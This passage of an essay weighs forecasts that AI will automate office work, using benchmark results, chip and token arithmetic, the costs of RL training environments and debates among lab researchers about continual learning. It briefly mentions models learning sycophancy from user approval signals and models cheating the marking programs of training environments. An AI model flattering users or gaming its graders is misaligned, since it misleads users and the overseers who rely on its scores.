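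Longer tasks are not consistently harder for agents. On the index, agents did no worse on projects that took professionals longer, but on *OSWorld 2.0* the models completed 20 to 24% of the shortest tasks and none of the longest. This may be because a long illustration project can consist mostly of work that a model does quickly, whereas a long office task usually contains more facts to keep track of.

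Other tests are closer to ordinary office jobs. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes Agents' Last Exam, which has more than 1,000 tasks contributed by experts in 55 professional subfields. The best score on its current version is 47.5%, by GPT-6.2 Astra. Only about a third of its public tasks depend mainly on graphical software. Snorkel AI also lists the best results on several narrower tests:

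| Test | Work | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| SnorkelLegal | Legal procedures and evidence | 46.0% |
| SnorkelUnderwrite 2.0 | Insurance decisions from incomplete evidence | 30.5% |
| SnorkelFinance 2.0 | Financial analysis and compliance | 25.1% |
| WorkplaceAgents | General professional work | 21.2% |
| SnorkelRevOps | Sales records and controls | 18.4% |
| MBABench 2.0 | Financial models in spreadsheets | 15.8% |

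The makers of these tests want them to be hard, so a score of 25% doesn't mean a model can do a quarter of a financial analyst's job. A high score wouldn't mean it could do the whole job either. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and a third test. They expected progress on the tests to accompany real usefulness, but found the tasks too well defined and self-contained to show that AI could automate an entire profession.

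The average project in the Remote Labor Index paid about $580. The testers capped Fable 5's spending at $150 per project. If every attempt reached that cap, each acceptable result would cost about $950. At that cost, hiring a freelancer would be cheaper unless the client could tell in advance which projects Fable 5 would complete acceptably.

### How many workers could the chips run?

Even a perfect office agent needs computing power. In May 2025 Patel estimated that the world had the equivalent of about 10 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and expected 100 million by 2028. He took the later figure from *AI 2027*, a scenario about very rapid AI progress. Some people estimate that an H100 does about as much computation as a human brain. If an AGI were as efficient as a brain, these chips could run 10 million AGIs in 2025 and 100 million in 2028.

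In a different calculation, Douglas estimated that a model with 100 billion parameters might produce 1,000 tokens a second on one H100. Patel remembered a paper that put human thought at about 10 tokens a second. One chip would then produce as much thought as 100 people, and 100 million chips as much as 10 billion. Douglas had just said that the result might be tens of millions of geniuses rather than a doubling of the world's population, so their estimates varied widely.

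The token counts from *OSWorld 2.0* make it possible to check this against real tasks. A chip producing 1,000 tokens a second would produce 5.76 million in 1.6 hours. Opus 4.8 used an average of 224,000 tokens per attempt, so the chip could make about 26 attempts, and about five would succeed at the model's 20.6% success rate. One chip would therefore do the work of roughly five people, not 100. With GPT-5.5, which used far fewer tokens, it would do the work of about 20.

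Even these figures are probably too high, because the largest models run more slowly than Douglas assumed and the tasks they complete tend to be the easier ones. The calculation also counts only the tokens a model writes. At the price gentic.news lists for Opus 4.8, writing accounts for less than $6 of the roughly $72 that each attempt cost. Most of the rest was presumably spent on reading screenshots and rereading earlier steps, so Patel had good reason to worry about the cost of input. On the other hand, chips can run all night, and newer models need less computation for the same task.

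If each chip did the work of five people, 100 million chips would still do the work of 500 million people if they were used for nothing else. But Douglas thought it highly likely that AI companies would be badly short of computing power for running models in 2027 and 2028, while chipmakers caught up. His forecast of an AI office worker by May 2027 could therefore come true without enough computing power to replace most office staff.

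### Employment as evidence

Employment is a poor measure of whether AI can do office jobs. Suppose someone checks every task an agent does and redoes the failures. If checking takes a quarter as long as doing the work, and the agent succeeds 44% of the time, the person still spends 25% + 56% = 81% of the original hours. A team of five might cut one job, or might use the time to answer customers faster. At a success rate of 15.8%, using the agent would take 9% longer than doing everything by hand.

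A model can therefore do a substantial share of an office's tasks without anyone losing a job. Bricken also expected some industries to adopt AI very slowly, because someone has to give the agents access to the right systems and people may want to stay involved. Steady employment in those industries would show little about what the models could do.

Patel thought this explanation went too far. He argued that large companies were holding back because it was hard to get normal human work out of the models, not because their managers were stodgy. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to use them on his own podcast. Claude could rewrite a transcript, but he still hired a person because Claude didn't learn his preferences, a limitation in the model that a more enthusiastic manager couldn't fix.

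Job losses are ambiguous evidence too, since companies also cut staff when business is bad or borrowing is expensive, and some may stop hiring because they expect AI to improve. Employment data would be more informative if jobs disappeared mainly in work that agents can complete without much checking, and stayed steady in similar offices where agents can't do that. The clearest evidence for Douglas's drop-in worker would be companies filling ordinary vacancies with agents without changing the job descriptions.

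## Training every task separately or learning on the job

If an agent can't take over a whole office job, a company could still teach it the job one task at a time. Bricken and Douglas described this fallback to Patel in May 2025, and Douglas called it "so trivially worthwhile" compared with total salaries. Neither estimated the cost, which depends heavily on how many employers need the same task.

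### The cost of teaching an occupation

Suppose a million people in an occupation earn $80,000 each, or $80 billion a year. (All the figures here are invented.) Their work consists of 5,000 tasks that are the same at every employer, and training a model on each task costs $100,000. Training on all of them would cost $500 million, less than 1% of the occupation's annual pay. A developer that charged only 5% of the salaries would earn $4 billion a year and recover the training cost in under seven weeks, so Douglas is clearly right about an occupation like this.

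But suppose these people work at 50,000 firms, and each firm also has 200 tasks of its own, such as an unusual discount scheme or a stock database that somebody built in 2009. That adds 10 million tasks.

| Cost of training per task | 5,000 shared tasks | 10 million tasks specific to one firm | Firm-specific cost in years of the occupation's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $500 million | $1 trillion | 12.5 |
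| $8,000 | $40 million | $80 billion | 1 |
| $1,000 | $5 million | $10 billion | 0.125 |

The average firm in this example employs 20 of these people and pays them $1.6 million a year. To get its money back within a year, it can spend at most $8,000 on each of the 200 tasks, even if the model replaces all 20 people. If people still have to check the work and handle exceptions, and the firm saves only a quarter of their pay, the limit drops to $2,000. A bank with 2,000 such employees pays them $160 million a year and could easily afford $100,000 per task. Large employers should therefore adopt hand-teaching long before small ones.

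Firms also change how they work. If the 20-person firm replaces half of its own tasks every year, then at $100,000 per task it would pay $10 million a year to save at most $1.6 million. At $1,000 per task it would pay only $100,000 a year. So whether Bricken was right depends on how much office work is common to many firms and how cheaply developers can make RL environments for the rest.

### What developers pay for environments

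Most of the environment business is private, but Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI labs. Several put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, though a few especially complex software tasks cost $20,000. The software in which the model practises costs extra. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee had heard of prices around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a workplace messaging program like Slack. But developers can set hundreds of tasks in one copy, so the software may add only $100 to $1,000 to the price of each task.

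The industry uses "task" to mean a single exercise, such as making a pivot table of revenue by region from one dataset, so these prices are further from the cheap end of the table than they look. Practising this once doesn't teach a model to do a company's monthly reporting. If it needs 50 exercises (another invented number) to learn one part of a job, the exercises alone cost $10,000 to $100,000.

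The developer then has to pay for the model's attempts. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts per exercise, 500,000 tokens per attempt and $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480 per exercise for each training run. Five runs would cost $2,400, more than the purchase price of most exercises. R1-Zero made only 16 attempts at each question, which would lower the cost to $120 per run. But harder exercises need more attempts, and some of Barber and Denain's interviewees would accept an exercise that the model solves once in 64 or 128 tries. Mechanize's assumptions deserve some suspicion because it sells expensive environments and concludes that cheap ones are a false economy.

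Labs buy a lot of cheap RL exercises. Mechanize's *how bad data teaches models to write* says labs need huge numbers of them because a model learns so little from each one.

*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis by the newsletter SemiAnalysis, reports that more than 35 new companies were selling environments by January 2026. Most had fewer than 20 employees and no more than three customers. OpenAI had bought copies of hundreds of websites, which it can reuse for later models. Anthropic was working with more than a dozen suppliers and was often a new company's first customer, probably because it wanted competition to lower prices. Some contracts give one lab exclusive use at four or five times the normal price, so several labs may each pay to teach the same thing. In the invented occupation, even five labs paying separately for the shared tasks would spend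 only about 3% of a year's salaries.

Actual spending has been much smaller than the headlines suggested. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. But Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, estimated that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on environments for coding and computer use, and forecast that this would grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Fivefold growth from $50 million would bring it to $250 million. For comparison, Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

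Douglas had pointed out this imbalance in May 2025. He told Patel that if labs spent as much on people as on chips, the data supplier Scale AI would have revenue of about $10 billion. Its 2024 revenue was a little over $1.4 billion.

Spending on human expertise has grown quickly since then. Mercor, which hires doctors, lawyers and other professionals to help train models, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026 (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*). About 91% of this came from companies that build general-purpose models, and Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to the professionals. By June, its revenue was running at more than $2 billion a year (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). These figures include evaluation and marking as well as environments, but they suggest the labs are seriously pursuing something like Bricken's plan.

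### Can AI build the environments?

Ten million tasks would be far too many for the industry as it works now. Barber and Denain's interviewees said the main difficulty was making more environments without lowering their quality. Experts are fairly easy to find, but somebody has to manage them, check that they aren't pasting in a chatbot's answers, and revise each marking program many times until models can't cheat it. One lab researcher complained about "a large amount of useless bad environments", many of them buggy websites hastily made with AI.

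Developers have already automated much of this for programming. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, which started with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub. A language model worked out how to install each piece of software. The project then ran the tests before and after the human programmer's fix, and kept a task only if the fix made failing tests pass without breaking others. About 5% of the changes became tasks, 21,336 in all. Another project, SWE-smith, uses a model to put bugs into working code and keeps the bugs that make an existing test fail. DeepSeek used more than 24,000 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

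At this scale, each new task costs very little because programmers have already written the tests and published the correct answers. Someone could copy the method in accounting by taking a month of audited accounts, inserting errors, and rewarding a model for finding them. This might work well for errors, but it wouldn't teach the model when to let a good customer pay late. That would require records of such decisions and whether they turned out well, which office workers keep far less often than records of what they did.

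Mercor is now counting on firm-specific work. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, which announces $750 million in new funding, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes that models lack knowledge of both how people do a task in general and how a particular company does it, and that an agent needs both to succeed. Riley reports that Mercor builds a test for each corporate customer from that customer's own standards, then trains a model to meet them. Mercor expects model developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030.

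Mercor sells custom training, so it has a financial interest in saying that everyone needs it. But if Mercor is right, much of office work falls in the expensive column of the table. The customers named in its pitch to investors include Citi, a bank that can afford custom training.

### The saxophone and the macrophage

Patel thought a more basic problem than cost was that users can only give a language model notes, and that no notes would ever be good enough to teach a skill. In June 2025 Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has never played, reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker.

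He wanted continual learning, in which a system gets lastingly better at a job by doing it, without the developer running a separate round of training. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked. When he wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions for the first four paragraphs were bad, and he rewrote them himself. After that the suggestions improved, but when the session ended, the model lost everything it had learned. Summaries didn't solve this. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, sometimes undid an improvement it had worked out with him because its summary of the session had left out the reason for the change.

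The blogger thezvi, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, thought that Patel was giving up too easily. If four rewritten paragraphs are enough to teach the model his style, Patel could start every session with a collection of them. If the agent keeps undoing an improvement, someone can explain it in a code comment, as programmers do for one another. And unlike the saxophone teacher, a user can start again with the model in exactly the same state as many times as they like.

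These answers work well for anything people can write down, including much of what a firm does differently from its competitors. A discount scheme, for example, is much easier to teach through written instructions than the saxophone is. The answers work less well for an editor's sense of which clip an audience will enjoy. Patel's editors might not be able to explain that sense even to a new colleague, though the colleague could pick it up by working with them.

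Douglas thought training could teach models what notes could not. He suspected that models would become incredible at whatever Patel wanted if someone built an RL feedback loop for his podcast, but users had no way to set one up. Ryan Greenblatt, the safety researcher who had commented on Patel's essay, agreed that simple fine-tuning and a little RL would probably solve Patel's podcasting problems, and that a model might run the training itself. He thought nobody had yet turned this into an easy-to-use product.

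But the feedback would be hard to interpret. Douglas said that a thumbs-up from a user can be a terrible training signal, and mentioned OpenAI's trouble with sycophancy, in which a model learns to flatter. He also said that when a suggestion from Claude is 90% right, he tends to close it and copy out the part he wants. A system trained on his clicks would learn that the suggestion was bad.

In his December essay, Patel described a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist thought it would be a long time before AI could do her job. When asked what AI would struggle with, she said she had lately been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that classifying images was a textbook problem and that "we could easily train for that".

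Patel thought this reply missed why people are worth employing. The biologist can learn what her laboratory's slides look like, and next month she can learn something else, without anybody building a training pipeline. If she spends two hours a week on the slides and her time costs $100 an hour, automating the task saves about $10,000 a year. A $100,000 pipeline would take ten years to pay for itself, and the laboratory will probably have changed its slides by then.

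The researcher's answer would be much better if a general model could learn the difference from a dozen labelled slides in its instructions. The biologist's task would then be easy to teach, though someone would still have to label the slides and notice when the laboratory changed its methods.

Patel, who disagreed with Bricken, thought that less than 25% of office employment would have disappeared if AI progress had stopped in June 2025. He thought more training data wouldn't change this much, because models might do many parts of a job passably but still be unable to build up the knowledge an employee has. Greenblatt also doubted that AI would automate office work on a massive scale without further progress. Thezvi disagreed, expecting companies to redesign work around whatever the models could do.

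The estimate is only an intuition, and even if it is right, the change could be very large. Patel put the annual pay of the world's knowledge workers at tens of trillions of dollars. If the total is $20 trillion, 20% of it is $4 trillion a year, which is plenty to pay for environments. He may be right that Bricken's "every single task" is far too ambitious but still underestimate how much of the work is worth automating.

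### Patel's dilemma

By December 2025, Patel had turned his objection into a dilemma for people who expected AGI soon and also welcomed the growth of RL. He used "AGI" to mean something like a system that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. People don't have to rehearse every piece of software they might ever use. If models will soon learn on the job too, he argued, then paying people to teach them Excel in advance is pointless. If they won't, AGI is not near, because nobody can build in everything a job requires.

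Patel saw the same problem in robotics. With very little practice, a person can do useful work by operating today's robot arms remotely, so the hardware is good enough. But robotics companies still have to visit a thousand homes to collect data on folding laundry, because their algorithms don't learn the way people do.

He also quoted the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who called the hiring of doctors and PhDs to write training questions "a large-scale reprise of the expert systems era". Expert systems, popular in the 1980s, were programs that followed rules engineers had written from interviews with specialists. They could be impressive on the cases their builders had thought of, but were expensive to extend and maintain. Millidge argues that experts now supply worked examples instead of rules, and that an AGI shouldn't need so much help. This made Millidge slightly more inclined to expect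 AGI later.

The comparison with expert systems is fair about where the effort goes, but less fair about the results. An expert system had only its rules, while a language model starts with everything it learned in pre-training, and its skills sometimes carry over to related fields. RL also lets a model discover methods that no expert showed it. But if pre-training barely covers most office work, developers could, much like the people who wrote rules for expert systems, have to keep adding cases indefinitely.

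The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because training can be worth buying even if it is useful only briefly. In the example at the start of this section, a developer recovers the cost of 5,000 shared tasks in under seven weeks, so it should buy them even if it is certain that models will learn on the job a year later. A lab that isn't certain has a further reason to buy them, since it needs something to sell if continual learning takes ten years. The purchases suggest that labs don't expect to solve continual learning within months, but few people had said they would.

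Patel anticipated the defence that labs only need enough RL to build an automated AI researcher, which will then solve continual learning. He replied that an AI researcher has no use for a consultant's skill with PowerPoint, so labs that pay to teach models this skill must expect them to remain poor at learning for themselves. His reply is less convincing because the labs also have customers. A company that needs billions of dollars for chips has good reason to train models to make slides for consultants, whatever it believes about AGI.

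The other half of the dilemma is more convincing, since a system that needs a training project for each new piece of work will not automate 95% of office jobs. But Bricken's fallback already assumed models without general intelligence, so the dilemma makes his argument no stronger or weaker than it was after the arithmetic.

### Teaching a skill once

Developers can spread the cost of teaching a skill over every copy of a model, so it may be worth teaching a model to use browsers and spreadsheets in advance, even if it could learn to use them on its own. Patel agreed about common tools, but said people were "underrating how much company and context specific skills are required to do most jobs".

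Thezvi added that Patel had left out most of what it takes to train people. A doctor in the United States needs a college degree, four years of medical school and, by thezvi's count, four years of residency. Many other employees aren't profitable for years. Thezvi also cited a rough estimate by Claude that people spend one hour learning for every two hours working, and that a little under half of that learning happens on the job.

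This correction is useful, since needing medical school doesn't show that doctors can't learn. But when a hospital changes its record system, its doctors learn the new one on the job. Claude estimates that a developer could do more than half of human learning once, for all copies of a model. Patel says models can't do the rest.

### A difference of degree

Greenblatt thought Patel was wrong to treat RL as fundamentally different from human learning. People adjust after noticing that something went well or badly, which is roughly what RL does. He thought AIs were worse than people at judging their own work and learned much less from each experience, but he considered both weaknesses matters of degree and saw progress on both.

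He supported this by comparing computing power. A human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and AI companies would soon use 10²⁷ to train one model, about 3,000 times as many. If models learned as much as people do from the same experience and computation, they would already be vastly superhuman. Since they aren't, they must need either more examples or much more computation for each example. Greenblatt expected labs to compensate by building many environments and teaching each skill once for all copies of a model. He thought they would probably automate AI research before any model learned as efficiently as the best humans.

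He also doubted that an inability to learn on the job was the main thing holding agents back in mid-2025. He thought they were usually just confused or bad at long tasks. Agents have improved a good deal on both since then, so the inability to learn on the job should now account for more of what still holds them back.

Greenblatt is probably right that the gap is one of degree, but it can still be big enough to determine what a firm can automate. Suppose a clerk learns a supplier's odd invoicing habits from three corrections, and a model needs 3,000. If the supplier sends 50 invoices a year, the model would need 60 years of invoices. More chips wouldn't produce more invoices from that supplier, although a developer could try to invent realistic ones.

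### Thousands of copies

In a comment on Patel's December essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and lead author of *AI 2027*, considered how a collective of AIs could learn, rather than a single agent. He imagined a company of AIs inside an AI company. They would read the records of agents at work, talk to customers, and notice when agents were failing because they lacked a skill. Then they would build environments for that skill, train on them and update the model, doing the equivalent of thousands of engineers' work. The collective might need 1,000 times as much data as a person to learn a new job, but it could still learn faster because tens of thousands of copies would be collecting the data.

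Douglas had made a similar suggestion in May. Patel described copies of a model learning different jobs and pooling what they learned, and Douglas said this would matter even if the copies learned a thousand times less efficiently than humans.

This is the best reply to the dilemma, because it rejects the choice Patel offers. The system would learn on the job by building environments, so today's clumsy version of this could be an early form of continual learning. The reply is weaker when the same arithmetic is applied to a small firm. Suppose a person needs 20 examples to learn a task, so the collective needs 20,000, and each copy comes across one example a day. If 10,000 copies do the task, they collect enough examples in two days, but if the task exists at only one firm, which runs three copies, they need about 18 years.

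Kokotajlo acknowledged a limit of this kind, writing that the collective couldn't learn to win a war because it can't send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. The same limit applies to many important events in an office, such as a merger or a quarrel with the firm's only supplier.

For the small firm, the collective would have to rely on simulated practice, and the engineers' labour would then cost only computing power. But at Mechanize's figure of $480 per exercise, training on 50 exercises would cost $24,000, three times what the 20-person firm could afford for each task. With 16 attempts at each exercise instead of 64, the training would cost $6,000, which the firm could just afford if the model replaced everyone. Environments that AIs build for nothing would therefore help a great deal, but reaching the table's $1,000 per task would also require cheaper computation or fewer exercises.

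Kokotajlo also thought, like Douglas, that RL in enough different environments might make models more general. He imagined agents that could handle an unfamiliar situation by working it out and taking notes. If he is right, a lab that buys thousands of unrelated environments, including ones for PowerPoint, is teaching its model how to learn. Researchers could test this by training one model on 100 environments and another on 10,000, then measuring how many corrections each needs in a job neither has seen. Results on transfer are mixed, so it is far from certain that the second model would do better.

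Kokotajlo and Patel disagreed less than their essays suggest. In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any office job as easily and quickly as a person. Kokotajlo gave even odds that this would happen by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to speed up AI research before then and fit several years of progress into one.

### Continual learning in 2026

Patel predicted in December 2025 that in 2026 labs would probably release something they called continual learning, and that it would be real progress. He expected human-level continual learning to take another five to ten years. He thought improvement would be gradual, as it had been with models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt. GPT-3 was already remarkable at this, and researchers were still improving the ability five years later.

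Agents still do much of their remembering by writing notes and rereading them. This works best in programming, where the code itself is a detailed record of what the agent has done, so an agent that spends weeks on a C compiler can always check its earlier work. Agents did worse in the office simulations of June 2026, where they forgot instructions and missed new messages during tasks that take a person under two hours. An agent that loses track of a rule change within a few hours won't develop a feel for a firm's customers over several months.

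Companies can also retrain a model on records of its work. Kourabi and Patel report that the coding companies Cursor and Windsurf use customer data to train their own competitive models, and Mercor now offers training on other companies' work. Retraining changes the model itself, but it happens in separate rounds, so a correction doesn't help until the next round. In *AI 2027*, these rounds become weekly and then daily before researchers find a more elegant method. Commercial retraining in 2026 resembles an early stage of that process, with people still doing much of the work of building the tests.

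Updating a model continuously is harder because the same weights store many skills, so changing them to add a new skill can damage existing ones. Researchers call this forgetting. A developer can avoid it by retraining on all the old and new data, but that becomes expensive as the data accumulate.

Some methods do handle this well on narrow problems. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) tested several on maintenance records from the engineering company Bosch, whose product configurations grew to 25 over five years. The models had to learn each new configuration without getting worse at the earlier ones, and the machines produced too much sensor data for Bosch to keep it all and retrain repeatedly. Continual learning methods cut measures of maintenance cost by more than 40% compared with the alternatives, which included ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model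 for each configuration.

The factory's problem resembles that of the accounts assistant facing a second ledger system. But the Bosch models make one kind of prediction from sensor readings, and maintenance records can show whether a prediction was right. The accounts assistant would have to work out for itself that a customer's puzzled email meant it had made a mistake, and which of the forty things it did that week had prompted the email.

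Patel's standard for 2032 is an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would. An employer could measure progress towards this by counting the corrections the editor needs each month. A good human editor needs far fewer in the sixth month than in the first. If an agent still needs as many, it hasn't learned the job, even if its work was good on the first day.

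## How much weight inside knowledge deserves

An employer can count an agent's mistakes only after somebody releases the agent. Researchers at AI companies use models that nobody else has tried and see training results that never leave the building, so perhaps outsiders should believe them even where the public evidence is mixed. As an argument, this appeal to inside knowledge goes roughly as follows:

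1. Lab researchers have seen relevant evidence that outsiders haven't.
2. They expect AI to automate most office work within a few years.
3. People who have seen more of the evidence are more likely to be right.

Conclusion: outsiders should move towards the researchers' view.

People rightly accept arguments from inside knowledge when doctors and engineers make them. How much a researcher's confidence should change their minds about this forecast depends on how often researchers would sound confident if they were wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives the forecast a 40% chance and thinks that 90% of the lab researchers who appear on podcasts would be confident if it were true, and 60% if it were false. Hearing one confident researcher then multiplies the odds by 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5, which raises the chance to 50%. If only 30% would be confident if it were false, the chance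 would rise to 67%.

Hearing from more researchers may not help much. Four independent researchers would raise the chance from 40% to about 77%, but if the four are colleagues who have all looked at the same charts, the other three may add almost nothing to the first.

### What Douglas and Bricken had seen

Douglas and Bricken described surprisingly few private observations in May 2025. One was a single success that Bricken remembered from the first time he used Anthropic's internal computer-use demo. It planned a camping trip, checking the weather and navigating what he thought was a US government booking site.

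He also told Patel that the agent that found the hidden flaw in another model had surprised even people inside Anthropic. This is better evidence, because his colleagues presumably knew well what Claude could do. But people are more likely to share surprising successes than ordinary failures. Bricken said that a friend's organisation, FutureHouse, had used models to help discover a new drug, but this report was second-hand, and he told Patel to wait for the full announcement.

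Much of their other evidence was public. Anyone could use Claude Code, read DeepSeek's papers or look up OpenAI's medical test, so outsiders have less reason to defer to the insiders on this evidence. The insiders also weren't always better informed. When Patel raised the Tsinghua study, Douglas said he wasn't sure how much RL it had used.

Private access didn't settle the arguments inside Anthropic either. Bricken said there was "active debate" at the company, even within his own team, over what the models could and couldn't do.

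The two men relied most on explanations of why models were still failing. These explanations matter more than the anecdotes because they determine how to interpret a disappointing result. If models were bad at computer use because few people had worked on it, their failures were little evidence against the method.

### When nobody has tried

Douglas said outsiders didn't appreciate "just how far from a perfect machine these labs are". No lab had a thousand people working on computer use, and staff built every part of a model under severe time pressure. Patel asked Douglas what he was doing all day, since Douglas thought getting a model to do taxes would take only one person-month of effort.

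Patel objected that "if someone cares about it" was not a real prediction. Bricken said it was, because the work wasn't hard and somebody just had to "connect all the pipes". Patel replied that he wanted to know whether anyone would connect them. Douglas and Bricken were predicting what a model could learn, while Patel wanted to know what he would be able to use.

An explanation like Douglas's can be tested if he says in advance how much effort is enough, and if outsiders can measure that effort separately from the result. "If someone cares" sets no limit on the effort required, but "one person-month" nearly meets both conditions. A lab could assign one researcher to taxes for a month, then ask accountants to mark several hundred returns the model hadn't seen. If the model did badly, Douglas would be wrong.

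In May 2025, it was easy to believe that tasks such as tax preparation hadn't been automated because researchers hadn't got to them. Bricken's team had grown sixfold since he joined, yet he was mentoring only one of the five projects he wanted people to work on through Anthropic's fellowship programme. But if a month's work would let a company sell tax preparation to millions of people, this explanation gets less believable each year that nobody does the work. Either researchers keep finding something more valuable to do, or the job takes much longer than a month.

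Small gaps also add up, so Douglas could be wrong about the date even if he is right about every task. If each of the 5,000 shared tasks in the invented occupation needed one person-month, the total would be 417 person-years. A hundred researchers would need more than four years to finish that one occupation.

His own record is a reason for caution too, since he had already changed his mind once about why agents were failing.

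### What people can see from inside a lab

Lab staff should be good at judging where their own training runs are heading. In Latent Space's *IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* (2025), Ashvin Nair, who had worked on o1 and o3 at OpenAI, said that outsiders saw leaps while progress inside the company was smooth, with researchers steadily adding small improvements. Someone who can see those improvements coming has an advantage in predicting the next model.

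Costs are another example. DeepSeek's cheap model amazed many people in early 2025, but Bricken said that Anthropic could by then have retrained Claude 3 Sonnet, a model nine months older, for about the $5 million that DeepSeek had advertised. He thought DeepSeek had benefited from the same efficiency gains as everyone else, which few outsiders could have known. Researchers also know which obvious experiments nobody has had time to run, so their opinion that easy gains remain deserves some weight.

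They have no comparable view of other people's jobs. Bricken mentioned that he had overpaid his taxes as a graduate student, wondered whether a language model would have made the same mistake, and said he should almost test it. A tax accountant would have a much better idea of which returns go wrong and why.

Nair had learned that researchers can build a capability and still badly misjudge what it will change. When he joined OpenAI in 2022, a gold medal at the programming olympiad seemed so distant that he would have expected everyone to go on holiday once a model won one, because AI would be solved. Then a model did win one, and life was much the same. He pointed out that most programmers can't do olympiad problems at any decent level, yet AI companies were still struggling to automate most programming jobs.

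Patel divided the question in a similar way in June 2025. On computer use he wrote "far be it for me to contradict them on technical details", and then explained why he would bet against their forecast anyway. He could reasonably do both, because he had spent a long time trying to get useful work out of the models and so had evidence of his own. He also argued that he had seen no public evidence that models had come to need less data, but this counts for less because a lab that had solved the problem might well have kept it secret.

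Bricken thought many critics were in a weaker position than Patel, and was surprised by how many "just haven't really interacted with the models, or haven't in a while". Douglas added that they constantly moved the goalposts. Patel partly agreed, writing that some pessimists hadn't tried the best models on subjects they knew well. The complaint is fair against anyone who says models can't do something that a subscriber could watch them do. But people sometimes change their standard because the old one turned out to be a poor test, as happened with the olympiad.

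Even the people who build models may underestimate them by not testing them very hard. Douglas said that METR's evaluations let a model work for hours over many attempts, whereas he tended to give up after one failure and do the job himself, even though he would spend weeks training a new colleague.

### Shares, selection and secrecy

Near the end of the interview, Bricken praised a start-up that Anthropic had invested in and encouraged listeners to apply to Anthropic. "Anything to get your equity up, huh?" Patel joked. Employees who own shares in an AI company do get richer when investors expect it to automate office work.

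A financial interest makes confidence less informative. In the example above, 60% of researchers would be confident even if they were wrong, and a financial interest raises that figure. It can't show that they are wrong, since they would own the same shares and say the same things if they were right. Critics have interests too. Tworek has founded a company to look for new ways of learning. Nair had moved to Cursor, which builds its coding product and its models together. That strategy is more attractive if general-purpose models don't learn each customer's work by themselves.

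The companies' experts are also self-selected. Someone who thinks AI will matter enormously within five years is much more likely to join Anthropic than someone who expects it to take fifty. Bricken said he had tried to talk a talented friend out of a career in biology because the friend could be working on AI. Podcast hosts then choose among these experts, and they tend to prefer guests who are good company and have striking forecasts. Patel introduced Douglas and Bricken as his good friends.

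Agreement among lab researchers in a series of interviews is weaker evidence than a survey of everyone qualified to judge. But some of these researchers joined early because they had correctly understood where the technology was going, so the group may be selected for good judgement as well as enthusiasm. It's hard to tell from the interviews how much each mattered.

Confidentiality causes a different problem. Douglas could tell Patel that computer use was "well on track to be solved", but listeners couldn't see the results. Researchers probably can't describe failed training runs, either. They reveal less by expressing general optimism than by describing a specific failure, so the public may hear more good news than bad. This is a reason to discount vague confidence, though a claim that is hard to check may still be true.

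### Insiders who disagree

If inside knowledge clearly supported the podcast case, people who had it should mostly agree. In October 2025 Tworek still thought OpenAI was on the right track, but by January he had left and concluded that a model can't become AGI if it stops learning after training, according to *Jerry Tworek on Why Static Models Will Never Be AGI* (2026), a written summary of an interview with him.

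Tworek still believed in RL as a way of teaching skills, and said there were "basically no limits" to improving a model on whatever its developers train it to do. But he complained that when a model gets stuck, it has no way to change what it knows in response to failure and becomes "hopeless pretty quickly", even if the user pastes in error messages or offers encouragement. He also thought training was too fragile for continual learning, since researchers work hard to stop a run from collapsing, while people rarely start talking gibberish after they learn something new.

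Part of this looks too strong now. By late 2026, agents could work for a long time on large programs, running them, finding mistakes and trying again. But in the office simulations, they still spent very little effort on recovering from mistakes. And when an agent does get itself unstuck, its weights don't change.

Most of the reasons the summary gives for Tworek's change of mind are things any regular user could have noticed, so he probably wasn't responding to secret results. Outsiders should therefore judge those reasons on their merits and give little extra weight to his old job.

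His old job does make his disagreement informative. With the invented numbers above, a lab researcher would express doubt 10% of the time if the forecast were true and 40% if it were false, so one doubter would lower the chance that it is true from 40% to 14%. But a researcher who leaves to pursue a different idea is likely to say that something is missing whether or not the forecast is true. If 50% of such researchers would say so when it was true and 80% when it was false, the chance would fall only to 29%.

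Nair's criticism dealt more directly with whether skill at one task spreads to others. At the NeurIPS research conference in December 2025, he called RL on language models a "weird funny tool". He said it could easily make a model the best in the world at what it trained on, but it "doesn't really generalize beyond the training distribution that much", meaning beyond the range of tasks the model has practised. Nair concluded that developers would have to add economically useful tasks to that range, which is roughly the fallback plan Douglas and Bricken had described.

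| Researcher | Can RL teach the tasks it trains on? | Does the skill spread to other work? |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas, May 2025 | Yes, with a clean enough score | He expected this to become obvious soon |
| Bricken, May 2025 | Yes | One useful habit was not yet spreading well |
| Nair, December 2025 | Yes, extremely well | Somewhat, but not much |
| Tworek, January 2026 | Yes, with almost no limit | Probably not very well |

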